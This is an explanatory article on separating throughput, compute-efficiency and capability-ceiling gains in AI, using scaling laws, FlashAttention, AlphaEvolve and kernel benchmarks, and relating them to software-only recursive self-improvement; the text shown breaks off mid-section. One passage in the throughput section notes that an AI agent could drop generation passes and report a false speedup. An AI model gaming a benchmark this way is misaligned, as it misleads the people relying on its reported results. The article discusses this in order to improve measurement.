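# Throughput, compute-efficiency and capability-ceiling gains: telling three kinds of algorithmic improvement apart, and which of them a recursive loop needs

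## Three kinds of algorithmic gain and how each changes the scaling curve

An algorithmic improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a change in how developers build or run an AI system, as opposed to a purchase of more or faster chips. It can make the same computation finish sooner, reduce the computation needed for a given result, or achieve a result that the old method could not reach with any amount of computation. Announcements of new methods often leave unclear which of these has happened, although a faster program that makes every run cheaper has quite different consequences from a method that raises the limit on what any budget can achieve.

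The difference also bears on a debate about the pace of AI progress. In a recursive loop, AI systems produce improvements to later AI systems, which then produce further improvements. Some loops would need new chips at every round, while others could in principle run on better software alone. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) analyses the software-only case, where the outcome depends on which grows faster, the difficulty of finding improvements or the systems' ability to find them.

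### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a program with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the model reads text broken into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of text, the parameters are adjusted slightly to improve the predictions. The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. A loss of 3.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 17%.

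Training a model is almost entirely arithmetic on decimal numbers, and each step of it is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A training run's compute, C, is the total number of these operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Chinchilla, the model introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its compute was about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

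These operations run on specialised chips. A chip has a peak rate, the number of operations per second that its arithmetic circuits could perform if they never had to wait. In practice they do wait, mostly for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a program achieves. A good deal depends on the kernels, the small programs that carry out single steps on the chip, such as the multiplication of two tables of numbers. The time a run takes on one chip is then

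chip time = C / (peak rate × utilisation).

Nothing in this formula shows how good the finished model is. For that, researchers use a scaling law: they train a series of ever larger models with one method, plot the loss against the compute, and fit a formula to the curve. A common form is

L = E + k·C^(-a).

L is the loss, E is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, k sets how far the curve lies above the floor, and the exponent a sets how fast the loss falls.

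The formula follows from a more detailed one. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with one term for the limited size of the model and one for the limited amount of data. For each budget C there is a best split between N and D. Under that split both terms shrink in proportion to C^(-αβ/(α+β)), so they merge into the single term k·C^(-a). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, list fitted values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which makes a about 0.154. (For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, researchers often fit an S-shaped curve to a score instead.)

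### What each gain holds fixed

With a throughput gain, a program performs the same operations and produces the same result, but finishes sooner or needs fewer chips. Suppose a run takes 10^20 FLOP on a chip with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation it lasts 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours. If a better kernel raises utilisation to 50%, the run lasts 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. The finished model has the same loss, because only the first formula has changed. Gundlach and colleagues give the real example of FlashAttention, a faster kernel for attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens to predict the next one. They class it among the advances that save time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

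A compute-efficiency gain achieves the same result with fewer operations. It is measured by the compute multiplier, which is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention, under which an algorithm is twice as good if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes the gain as shifting the whole curve to the left. It also multiplies the gain by the compute actually spent to get "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

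A method's ceiling is the best result it approaches as compute grows without limit and the other stated inputs, such as the training data, stay fixed. A method offers a ceiling gain over another if its ceiling is higher. Because lower loss is better, a ceiling on performance appears in the formula as a floor under the loss, E, and a ceiling gain lowers E.

### One curve with one number changed

To see what each change does to the multiplier, solve the scaling law for compute. A method needs

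C = (k / (L − E))^(1/a)

to reach a loss L. The multiplier is this quantity for the old method divided by the same quantity for the new one.

Suppose first that the new method has a smaller k and the same E and a. The term L − E cancels, and the multiplier is (k_old / k_new)^(1/a), which is the same at every loss and every compute budget. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives this result for two model designs and notes that the difference between their losses shrinks towards zero as compute grows, while the multiplier stays constant. A narrowing gap between two loss curves therefore does not show that the compute saving is shrinking.

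Now let the exponent rise from a_old to a_new. At equal loss the new method's k·C^(-a) must equal the old one's, and rearrangement gives

multiplier = (k_old / k_new)^(1/a_old) × C_new^(a_new/a_old − 1).

The exponent on C_new is positive, so the multiplier grows with the size of the run, making this a scale-dependent gain. Below some budget, the multiplier is less than one and the new method is the worse choice.

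If an improvement lowers the floor from E_old to E_new and leaves k and a unchanged, the multiplier is ((L − E_new) / (L − E_old))^(1/a). It grows without bound as L approaches the old floor. Below that floor, the old method can't reach L with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case of their definition, in which the old method would informally need "infinite" compute.

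The table compares the three cases using invented numbers. The old method has E = 1.8, k = 20 and a = 0.05. The first new method lowers k to 19.32. The second raises a to 0.055, with k adjusted so that its loss matches the old method's at 10^20 FLOP. The third lowers E to 1.7. Each cell gives the new method's loss at the given compute budget, followed by the multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss.

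| Change | 10^20 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old method) | 3.80 | 3.06 | 2.60 |
| k from 20 to 19.32 | 3.73; 2.0× | 3.02; 2.0× | 2.57; 2.0× |
| a from 0.05 to 0.055 | 3.80; 1.0× | 3.01; 2.5× | 2.53; 6.3× |
| E from 1.8 to 1.7 | 3.70; 2.8× | 2.96; 5.2× | 2.50; 15× |

Cutting k by 3.4% doubles compute efficiency at every level of compute, because the efficiency multiplier is the ratio of the old k to the new k raised to the power 1/a, which is 20 here. For the same reason, a 1% error in the loss above the floor changes the multiplier by about a fifth.

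The bottom row is hard to classify in practice. Only the new method can reach losses between 1.7 and 1.8, but it needs about 10^46 FLOP to get down to 1.8. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) puts the budget of a modern training run at 10^25 FLOP. At any feasible budget, this ceiling gain therefore looks like a compute-efficiency gain that grows with scale. In principle the curves differ, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by a constant factor if the exponent is better and by a growing factor if the floor is lower. The two can be hard to separate over the short range of budgets that most experiments cover.

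Real methods show both flat and rising multipliers. Chen and colleagues trained families of transformers with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, tuning each family separately. A deeper and narrower shape needed about 1.08 times less compute than the standard one at every budget, which is a better k. Another variant started training with fewer layers and copied some of them partway through, and its multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over the same range. They then trained one larger model, at eight times the largest budget in the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. This is decent evidence that the gain grows with scale over about three orders of magnitude of compute. Their projected multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP extrapolates four orders of magnitude beyond that range.

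Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so by the formula above, each tenfold increase in compute makes the multiplier about 2.4 times larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. These models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large runs are extrapolated far beyond the models tested.

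Researchers still disagree about how often a new method changes the exponent. Chen and colleagues describe the conventional view as being that design changes move only the constant, and they report that improvements to the constant are more common. The evidence conflicts for optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts the parameters. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured exponents of about 0.31 and 0.12 for two optimisers in a simplified mathematical model of learning. Gundlach and colleagues compared two common optimisers on small transformers and found hardly any difference in exponent. Their result should count for more because they tested language models, and Ramani and Jain leave open whether their own result carries over.

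Historical records do not settle this question either. Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of a scaling formula to roughly 231 published models. Their preferred version treats progress as growth in effective compute, but versions that let exponents differ or change over time predicted held-out results almost as well.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes scale-independent improvements, which add the same capability at any training budget, from scale-dependent ones, which can add far more at large budgets than at small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of scale dependence, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In a recursive loop with a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers who found many such algorithms would still have to wait for more chips to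 make full use of them.

### What the floor contains

The fitted E can depend on the training method as well as the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that any model's loss divides exactly into two parts. The first is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every next token. No algorithm can remove it, because people can finish a sentence in more than one way. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and training can reduce it. If a method could reduce this second part to zero, its floor would equal the entropy. If the method has some limit of its own, part of the error remains however much compute it receives, and the fitted E is the entropy plus that remaining error. The two can't be separated using the curve alone. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive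 Generative Modeling* (2020) therefore treats the fitted floor as an estimate of the entropy only under assumptions about what happens with infinite data and compute.

Even the entropy depends on how much context the method can use. Cagnetta and colleagues show that a model predicting from the previous n tokens can't achieve a loss below the entropy given those tokens, and that this entropy falls as n grows. A model limited to a few hundred tokens of context can't use a name mentioned two chapters earlier, however much compute it has. A longer window reduces the minimum achievable loss, so it is a ceiling gain in the strict sense.

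Estimates of E are also rough. The published values that Gundlach and colleagues collected, mostly for large web-text datasets, range from 1.68 to 2.01. Part of that spread comes from real differences between the datasets, but the spread is three times the cut of 0.1 in the invented example. The floor, E, is by definition the point furthest from the data, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further they are from the runs used to fit it.

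Some comparisons cannot detect a ceiling gain. Chen and colleagues fitted the floor on the standard transformer and then used it for every variant, so a variant with a lower floor would have appeared to have a better exponent. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor separately for their transformers and LSTMs, obtained values close to 1.9 each time, and then fixed it at 1.9. This is some evidence that the change of architecture did not move the floor, though fits to models this small constrain it only weakly.

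The ceiling also depends on which inputs are fixed. Suppose the supply of text runs out at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. D in the detailed formula then stops growing, and as models get larger their loss approaches E + B/D^β instead of E. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues list (E = 1.69, B = 410.7, β = 0.28), this limit is about 1.85. A method that extracts more from each token would lower the limit without changing the randomness of language.

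In an experiment of this type, Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, comparing ordinary transformers with looped ones, which apply one block of layers several times. They used weight decay, which penalises large parameters to limit how much a model memorises its training text. When the weight decay setting was fixed, the loss of every family eventually rose as the models grew, but families with more loops reached a lower minimum first. Against that baseline, looping looks like a ceiling gain, because enlarging an ordinary transformer past its minimum only made it worse. When the researchers retuned weight decay for each size of ordinary transformer, the baseline improved, and they report that looped models needed 2.2 times less compute to match its best loss. Whether looping counted as a ceiling gain or a compute-efficiency gain therefore depended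 on how carefully the baseline was tuned.

Loss is only a proxy for ability. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that Chinchilla, which used about the same training compute as the earlier and larger model Gopher, had a lower loss on every part of a broad collection of texts. Chinchilla also had a higher average score on a set of 57 exam subjects, 67.6% against 60.0%, but it did worse on four of them, including formal logic and college mathematics. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues note that training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful without making the original training more efficient. Because a method can gain on one measure and lose on another, any claim of an efficiency or ceiling gain should specify whether it refers to the loss on a particular body of text or the score on a particular test.

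### Efficiency and capability

Writers on recursive loops often use a coarser division. Eth and Davidson split software progress into efficiency improvements, which let a new system roughly match an old one using less compute, and capability improvements, which let it do new things or do the same things better. They add that the two overlap in practice, because a developer can use the saved compute to train a larger model, and larger models tend to have new abilities. In their examples, OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly gave equal performance at lower cost, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 gave greater ability.

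A compute-efficiency gain can also improve capability, because a method that needs half the compute reaches, at any budget, the loss that the old method would reach at twice the budget. In the invented example, a developer who keeps using 10^20 FLOP sees the loss fall from 3.80 to 3.73. The new model is better and may pass tests that its predecessor failed, but the floor is still 1.8 and the old method could have produced the same model with twice the compute. Throughput gains can also lower the loss. If higher utilisation fits 25% more operations into the same hours, the final loss is 3.78. So a capability improvement in Eth and Davidson's sense need not be a ceiling gain, and many are probably efficiency gains that someone chose to use for training larger models.

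A compute-efficiency gain cannot always be converted into a more capable model. Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, can cut the compute needed for a given ability by a large factor. But Epoch AI notes that it does not let a developer surpass the best model already trained by spending the same compute again, because the saving depends on already having the larger model.

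Eth and Davidson put efficiency and capability improvements on one scale by counting a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the cognitive output of AI systems as much as doubling efficiency would. This works when the better system does the job of two old ones, but not when it produces a result that no number of copies of the old system could, because no number of doublings is then equivalent. The problem matters for their subject because they judge that new abilities have mattered much more than cheaper versions of old ones. They base that judgement on economic importance and partly on anecdote, and do not separate abilities that came from a higher ceiling from those that came from a larger effective budget.

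### The order of the tests

A claimed improvement is best checked for a throughput gain first, then for an efficiency gain, and last for a ceiling gain. The first check compares operation counts. If the old and new programs perform the same computation and reach the same loss, but the new one runs faster, the gain is in throughput and the scaling curve does not change. Without this check, a well-written kernel can make an ordinary method look like a better algorithm. A real compute-efficiency gain can also be missed, because a method that halves the FLOP but also halves the utilisation saves no time.

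If the operation counts differ, the right comparison is between the compute each method needs to reach the same loss, repeated at several budgets. A single comparison gives a multiplier but cannot show whether that multiplier is constant or depends on scale.

The ceiling comes last because a method's failure to reach a result at one budget doesn't show that it would fail at a larger one. In the invented example, the old method misses a loss of 2.96 at 10^24 FLOP but reaches it at 5.2 × 10^24. Establishing a ceiling gain requires showing that no budget would have been enough, either with a proof about what the old method can compute or with an estimate of where its curve levels off.

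## How to measure a throughput gain

Measuring a throughput gain takes four steps:

1. State which computation must stay the same, and how much numerical error the new version may add.
2. Profile the whole job, which means recording how much of its time each part takes.
3. Time the changed part before and after, on the same chips and the same inputs.
4. Time the whole job again.

If only one part of a job is made faster, that part's speedup is at least as large as the speedup of the whole job. It is therefore tempting to advertise the part's speedup, but that is the least informative figure for someone who pays for the whole job.

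### Fixing the computation

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Sol-H3*, used AI agents to speed up MiniMax-H3, a model that generates video with sound. The model starts from random noise and cleans it up over a series of passes. *Sol-H3* fixes the number of passes and the other settings that define the output, which it calls the "generation contract". The agents may change only how the chips carry out the contract, for instance by merging two kernels or rearranging data in memory. Without this rule, an agent could drop some of the passes and report a speedup, even though the model would be making a different video.

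Li and colleagues' headline result shows why the rule matters, because it compares two different contracts. The optimised system is 12.7 to 17 times as fast as the original, but it makes 4 passes where the original makes 49. If the passes took up all the time, that cut alone would make the system 12.25 times as fast, leaving a factor of 1.04 to 1.39 for everything else. The remainder is somewhat larger in practice, since making fewer passes doesn't reduce the time spent encoding the prompt or decoding the video. Even so, most of the speedup comes from doing less work. Li and colleagues warn against confusing the two kinds of speedup, and they print the number of passes under their table.

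One of their changes does pass the strict test. The model uses an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts its behaviour. Each layer calculates its ordinary output and the adapter's correction separately, then adds them. The new kernels do this addition inside the next step, which avoids writing the sum to memory and reading it back. On three test videos, the output matched the original byte for byte at every pass. The median time for one video fell from 26.28 to 25.59 seconds, a saving of 2.6%.

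A faster alternative, which took 24.79 seconds, is to add the adapter's parameters to the model's parameters once, in advance. This would give the same output in exact arithmetic, but it produced a visibly different scene. The chip stores each parameter in 16 bits, and in the six layers that Li and colleagues inspected, 86% to 94% of the adapter's nonzero adjustments were so small that rounding erased them.

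Byte-for-byte agreement is too strict a test for many real improvements, because chips round after each operation and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When Li and colleagues decoded more pieces of video in one batch, the output changed by at most 0.014 on a scale from −1 to 1. The acceptable difference depends on the use, and the tester should set it before seeing the speedup.

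### Where the time goes

Much of the lost time is spent moving data. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory of a modern Nvidia chip as a series of levels, with larger levels being slower. Main memory sits outside the processor and holds the model. Each of the processor's cores has its own small, fast memory, which data must reach before the arithmetic units can use them. A simple kernel reads its input from main memory, performs one step and writes the result back, and the next kernel has to read that result from main memory. Fusing the two kernels keeps the intermediate result on the chip.

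A job that runs on several chips also has to pass data between them. In one profile of MiniMax-H3, each pass spent 341 milliseconds on attention and another 94 on exchanging data, of which 42 went on copying the data into the right order and 52 on sending it. Li and colleagues tried to combine three exchanges into one, but their initial version was 4.7% slower because it copied everything twice before sending it. They fixed this with a kernel that writes straight into the outgoing buffer. The change had to be timed because fewer exchanges did not guarantee less time.

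Scheduling also affects throughput, because if one core receives a long task near the end, the others finish and sit idle. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reduces this idle time by starting the longest tasks early, while keeping tasks that share data close together.

Profiling sometimes reveals a cause of delay that no kernel benchmark would find. On a consumer graphics card, the optimised MiniMax-H3 system takes 39.8 seconds per video, including 13.6 seconds to encode the text prompt. Only 0.5 seconds of that is calculation. The other 13.1 seconds go on loading and removing the text encoder, because the card cannot hold all the components at once. A card with more memory could therefore save about a third of the total time, while an infinitely fast encoding kernel would save about 1.3%.

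### FlashAttention

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known throughput gain in language models. For each token, attention uses three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score S, which measures how relevant the other token is. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

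w_j = exp(S_j) / Σ_k exp(S_k).

The output for the token is the average of the values, weighted by w. A text of N tokens has a table of about N² scores, and a model calculates many such tables in parallel. *Sim-FA* (2026) explains that programs used to write the scores to main memory. At 131,072 tokens and two bytes per score, a single table would fill 34 gigabytes.

This is hard to avoid because the sum in the formula seems to require every score before any weight is known. FlashAttention avoids that requirement by processing the keys and values in blocks and keeping three running quantities for each token: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ), and the weighted sum of the values (O). It subtracts m from each score before taking the exponential, to keep the numbers small. If a new block contains a larger score m′, it multiplies ℓ and O by exp(m − m′). At the end it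 divides O by ℓ, and the subtracted amount cancels.

Take a token with scores 1, 2 and 3 and values 10, 20 and 30. The direct formula gives weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and an output of 25.75. Suppose the program reads only the first two scores in its first block. It then has m = 2, ℓ = 1.368 and O = 23.68. The score of 3 arrives in the next block, so the program multiplies both sums by exp(−1), or 0.368, and adds the new terms. This gives ℓ = 1.503 and O = 38.71, so O/ℓ is again 25.75, even though the program never needed all three scores at the same time.

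The table of scores therefore never has to leave the chip. At 131,072 tokens, with values 128 numbers long, the output takes 34 megabytes, a thousandth of the space the scores would need. Memory use now grows in proportion to N instead of N², which made long inputs practical. The arithmetic still grows with N², so a text twice as long takes about four times as many operations. A longer context window can lower the floor under the loss, as the previous section explained, but that gain comes from the longer window, because the older program could have computed everything FlashAttention does with enough memory and time.

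FlashAttention does more arithmetic than the standard equations for attention require in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each parameter should change. The equations contain four matrix multiplications in this pass, but FlashAttention performs five, because recalculating the attention scores is quicker than fetching them from memory. Stashuk and colleagues also describe a kernel that saves arithmetic. When a token may look only at earlier tokens, some blocks of scores have no effect on the output, and their kernel skips one such block that a simpler kernel would calculate. A tester should therefore fix the function being computed and count the operations it requires, because counting every operation the chip executes would give a kernel a higher score for doing unnecessary work.

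*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the original FlashAttention at two to three times the speed of the standard implementation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Zadouri and colleagues report that FlashAttention-4, which is designed for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, reaches up to 1,613 trillion operations per second on the B200, or 71% of that chip's peak. They also report that it is up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language for writing kernels.

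Part of the improvement comes from how FlashAttention-4 handles the exponentials in softmax. In each clock cycle, a B200 core can perform 8,192 matrix operations but only 16 exponentials. For a typical block, the two kinds of work take 2,048 cycles each, so a kernel that did them one after the other would leave the matrix units idle half the time. FlashAttention-4 overlaps them, and it calculates some of the exponentials on other circuits with a polynomial approximation. The approximation is less accurate than the dedicated circuit, but after rounding to 16 bits its largest relative error is 0.390%, compared with 0.389% for the dedicated circuit, a difference that a sensible tolerance would allow.

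A draft by Stashuk and colleagues, dated September 2026, reports a kernel that is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases. Its forward pass was 13% faster when every token could attend to every other, but 1.5% slower when tokens could not attend to later ones, as in most language models.

### From the kernel to the whole job

The effect of a faster part on the whole job follows from a simple calculation known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let the job take one unit of time, and let the changed part account for a share p of it. If that part becomes s times as fast, it takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speedup of the whole job is then

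speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). Speeding up a part that takes half the time can therefore at most double the speed of the whole job. The share of total time saved is p(1 − 1/s), so you can calculate p from the part's speedup and the saving on the whole job.

One real case comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Google's Gemini models. The kernel divides large tables of numbers into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the tables and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the size. The researchers collected table shapes from real users of the kernel, used half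 to optimise the rule, and kept the other half to test it on shapes AlphaEvolve had not seen.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. With s = 1.23, the kernel's share of the time was 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23), or about 5.3%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore speed up training by less than 6%. These inputs are rough, and if the 1% is rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Even at 8%, the greatest possible speedup is below 9%.

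Another 23% speedup of the kernel would also save less, 0.8%, because the kernel now takes about 4.4% of the shorter training time. To keep saving 1% at a time, engineers or agents have to speed up other parts of the job.

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32% in a model that serves users. That figure is for the kernel alone, so the effect on total serving time depends on the share spent on attention. If attention took 20% of serving time, the total would fall by 4.8%.

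The savings in labour may matter more than these percentages. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from several months to days. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives "weeks" instead of months. Either way, a team that can tune a kernel in days can tune many that were not previously worth the effort.

### Scheduling a data centre

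Google measured AlphaEvolve's other result in this area across its whole fleet of machines, so the result needs no conversion by Amdahl's law. A scheduler called Borg assigns jobs to the machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are free, those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them.

AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. For each machine, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use, and let r be the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

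−(c + r + r/c + c/r),

and the job goes to a machine with a high score. The last two terms are smallest when c and r are equal, so the formula favours machines on which neither resource runs out early. A job that would use 20% of both scores −2.4. One that would use 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75.

The researchers developed the formula in a simulator and tested it on recent workloads not used in the search. After Google installed it everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025, it had been in use for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind. This is sound evidence of a throughput gain, because the jobs did not change and the measurement came from live operation. But the figure covers all of Google's computing, so it does not mean that AI training became 0.7% faster.

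### Utilisation and the room that remains

Throughput gains have an upper limit that anyone can calculate. Rearranged for a training run on several chips, the earlier formula for chip time gives

utilisation = C / (number of chips × running time in seconds × peak rate).

Suppose a developer reports that a run of 10^25 FLOP took 13 days on 10,000 B200 chips. Each chip has a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, so the utilisation was about 40%. Better software could make the same run at most 2.5 times as fast on those chips, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

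The same reasoning applies to a single kernel. FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% utilisation on a B200, so it can become at most 1.4 times as fast there. But the 71% is for a favourable case, and a whole training run also spends time on communication, memory traffic and less efficient steps, so the run's utilisation has to be calculated with the formula above.

Some kernels have almost no idle time left to remove. When Stashuk and colleagues profiled their forward kernel on long inputs, the matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all the idle cycles would raise throughput by less than 4%. However, a kernel can keep the matrix units busy in every cycle and still fall short of the chip's advertised peak rate, because the chip can lower its clock speed to save power and then performs fewer operations per second.

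Shorter number formats can also increase speed, but only up to a limit, because a number cannot take up less than one bit (Byrnes 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). A 16-bit format can be halved only four times, so if each halving doubled the speed, the total gain would be a factor of 16. A shorter format may also change the result, in which case the improvement is no longer a pure throughput gain.

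Byrnes argues from these limits that optimisations for particular hardware cannot produce endless exponential growth. With the chips and the training method held fixed, he guesses that they might give a factor of 20 over a hasty first version, and perhaps 3 over a version that engineers have already worked on for months. Nanochat, a small model, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about 600 times less to train. Byrnes tentatively attributes a factor of 2.5 to optimisations, and the rest to cheaper hardware, better learning methods and better data. He says that he has no experience of training language models, and these numbers are guesses. The limits are much more certain, because they follow from the definitions.

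### Slow baselines

A speedup is a ratio, so a slow enough baseline can make it arbitrarily large. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe entering a kernel-writing contest with the help of AI coding agents. They compared each finished kernel with a plain PyTorch reference and with a version from FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models.

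| Kernel | Speedup over PyTorch reference | Speedup over FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 217× | 29.68× |
| Token selection for sparse attention | 494× | 18.05× |
| Gated delta network, reading a prompt | 21,078× | 13.70× |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 64× | 1.62× |
| Gated delta network, producing new tokens | 7,970× | 1.12× |

The kernel in the last row is nearly 8,000 times as fast as the reference, but only 12% faster than the program a user might otherwise have run. The reference exists mainly to define the correct answer, so beating its speed is little evidence of progress. The right baseline is the fastest available program for the same task, with its settings tuned as carefully as the new program's. Shui and colleagues also time the old and new kernels in the same round of tests, since an old measurement may reflect different software or conditions.

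The choice of average can also distort the result. Suppose one task falls from 100 milliseconds to 50, and another from 1 millisecond to 0.1. The speedups are 2 and 10, which average 6, but the total time has only roughly halved. The official contest score averages the speedups of the separate workloads, while the table above divides the old mean time by the new one. For a real job, each task should be weighted by how much time it takes.

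### Weak correctness tests

A kernel can run faster because it computes the wrong answer on some inputs. Stashuk and colleagues gain some of their speed by subtracting a constant from the attention scores instead of tracking the largest score. Any constant gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but on a chip a score far above the constant can overflow the number format and corrupt the output. Ordinary random inputs might never produce such a score, so a kernel with this fault could pass thousands of tests. For causal attention, in which tokens attend only backwards, their kernel takes its constant from the first block of scores, checks its sums as it runs, and recalculates any suspicious tile with the slower standard method. If users are likely to supply inputs that trigger this fallback, the timing should include them.

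Novikov and colleagues checked AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention kernel in two stages. During the search, the system compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, which takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Only the expert check supports a claim that the computation is unchanged, because random tests can miss inputs on which the two versions differ.

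Quality tests can also miss damage in cases they don't cover. Li and colleagues tried several forms of sparse attention, which skips some of the attention scores. In one case, the variant rated best for visual quality had badly degraded speech, so anyone testing only the visuals would have chosen it. The same can happen with a language model if it is tested on short questions but users send it long documents.

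### Double-counting and new chips

Even an accurately measured gain can be counted twice. Byrnes imagines a company whose training runs at 60% utilisation. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and utilisation falls to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. Training is now 1.5 times as fast as it was at the low point, and the company might record this as algorithmic progress.

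Suppose the company doubled its number of chips. Its useful computing rate has then doubled too, because utilisation is back where it started. The correct calculation includes the earlier fall in utilisation from 60% to 40%: 2 × (40/60) × 1.5 = 2. An analyst who leaves out the fall and multiplies the growth in chips by the engineers' factor of 1.5 gets 3. Byrnes describes a similar problem with number formats. If a new chip supports a shorter format and engineers make training work with it, the saving can be counted twice, as better hardware and as better software.

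Byrnes suggests this may explain a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that improvements in algorithms and efficiency are worth about a factor of 4 per year. Byrnes does not show that Anthropic counts this way, and he says he is still confused about what the estimate includes. Even so, the example is a useful warning for anyone who combines estimates of hardware growth and software progress from different sources.

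New hardware keeps making throughput gains available again, which is a good reply to the claim that they run out. Blackwell roughly doubled the speed of matrix arithmetic, but each core still calculates exponentials and reads its shared memory no faster than before. Zadouri and colleagues estimate that these operations would take 25% to 60% longer than the matrix arithmetic in typical attention workloads. PyTorch reports that the older kernel, FlashAttention-3, did not work on Blackwell because the new chips lack the matrix instruction it relied on.

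New hardware can also make an optimisation less useful. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200. Stashuk and colleagues estimate that, on the B300, the exponentials for a typical block take 1,024 cycles and the matrix arithmetic takes 2,048, so a cleverer way of calculating exponentials saves much less time.

Byrnes accepts that this work never ends, and compares it to running to stay in the same place. A company's utilisation may be the same every year even though its engineers have rewritten most of the kernels. Without their work, much of the new chips' speed would go to waste. But each new set of kernels can at most bring utilisation back towards 100%, and the growth from one generation to the next comes from the chips' rising peak rate. A recursive loop with a fixed stock of chips would not keep getting these throughput gains.

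## How to measure a compute-efficiency gain

Testers measure a compute-efficiency gain by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same target loss. They tune both methods equally well, train each at several sizes, and count all the compute used to reach the target. For each size, they report the compute multiplier and its uncertainty. Shortcuts in this procedure usually favour the new method. Gundlach and colleagues compared estimates for several well-known improvements and found that papers proposing an improvement reported clearly larger gains than later papers that tested it alongside others.

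### Matching the loss

Two training runs hardly ever end at exactly the same loss, so testers need a curve for the old method. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, fitted one for each model size:

L(D) = αD^(-B) + β.

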